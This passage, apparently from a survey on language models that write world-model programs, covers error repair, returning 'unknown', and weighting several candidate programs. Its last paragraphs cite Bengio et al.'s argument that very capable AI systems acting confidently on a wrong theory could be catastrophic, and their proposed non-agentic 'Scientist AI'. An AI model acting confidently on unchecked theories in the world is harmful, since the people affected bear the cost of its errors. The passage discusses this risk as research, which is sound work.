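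A language model cannot always repair an error, even when the error is visible. Holt and colleagues tested their method on tumour equations with invented extra terms. The test error was at most 0.25 when the extra term depended on quantities such as the treatments, but about 54 when it was a wave in time. The templates they printed for the tumour tasks do not pass the time to the code. If the template for this test also left out the time, neither the equations nor the network could have represented the wave, and a person would have had to change the template to fix the error.

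### Saying "unknown", or keeping several programs

A program can also handle a gap in its rules by returning no prediction. The Sokoban code could return "unknown" instead of a position when it encounters an object it has no rule for. The gap then stays visible and every prediction the code makes is still faithful, but a planner has no prediction to use for that step. This works only if something reveals the gap. The code can detect an unfamiliar gate by its new name, but a frictionless pendulum program can calculate an answer for every angle and speed, so nothing signals that friction is missing. The language model that wrote the program may not notice the gap either. Ahmed and colleagues remark that language models have a poor sense of the limits of their knowledge.

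Another response is to keep every program that fits the data reasonably well and weight each one by how probable it is. For the spring, 2.3x and 2x + 0.5x³ differ by at most 0.2 between −1 and 1, so a few noisy measurements there might not separate them. At x = 3 they predict 6.9 and 19.5. This disagreement is a reason not to trust either value, and it shows where a new measurement would be most useful. A hybrid with a single program and a residual gives only one prediction, with no sign of this uncertainty. But if all the programs lack the same term, their predictions can agree and still be wrong. *Bayesian Inference for Missing Physics* takes this approach with ten formulas, though it found them with a search over formulas, not a language model.

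WorldCoder deals with competing programs in the opposite way, by acting on one that predicts a reward and correcting it if the plan fails. A failed plan does little harm in a puzzle game, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that for very capable AI systems, acting confidently on a wrong theory could be disastrous. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own and does not act in the world. One part generates theories to explain the observations, and another uses them to answer questions. Both parts express uncertainty, so several theories can contribute to an answer.

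Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to generate the theories and approximate the probabilities, and they expect these approximations to improve with more computation. The theories are explicit, but a network still produces the answer, so someone would have to check that the answer follows from the theories.
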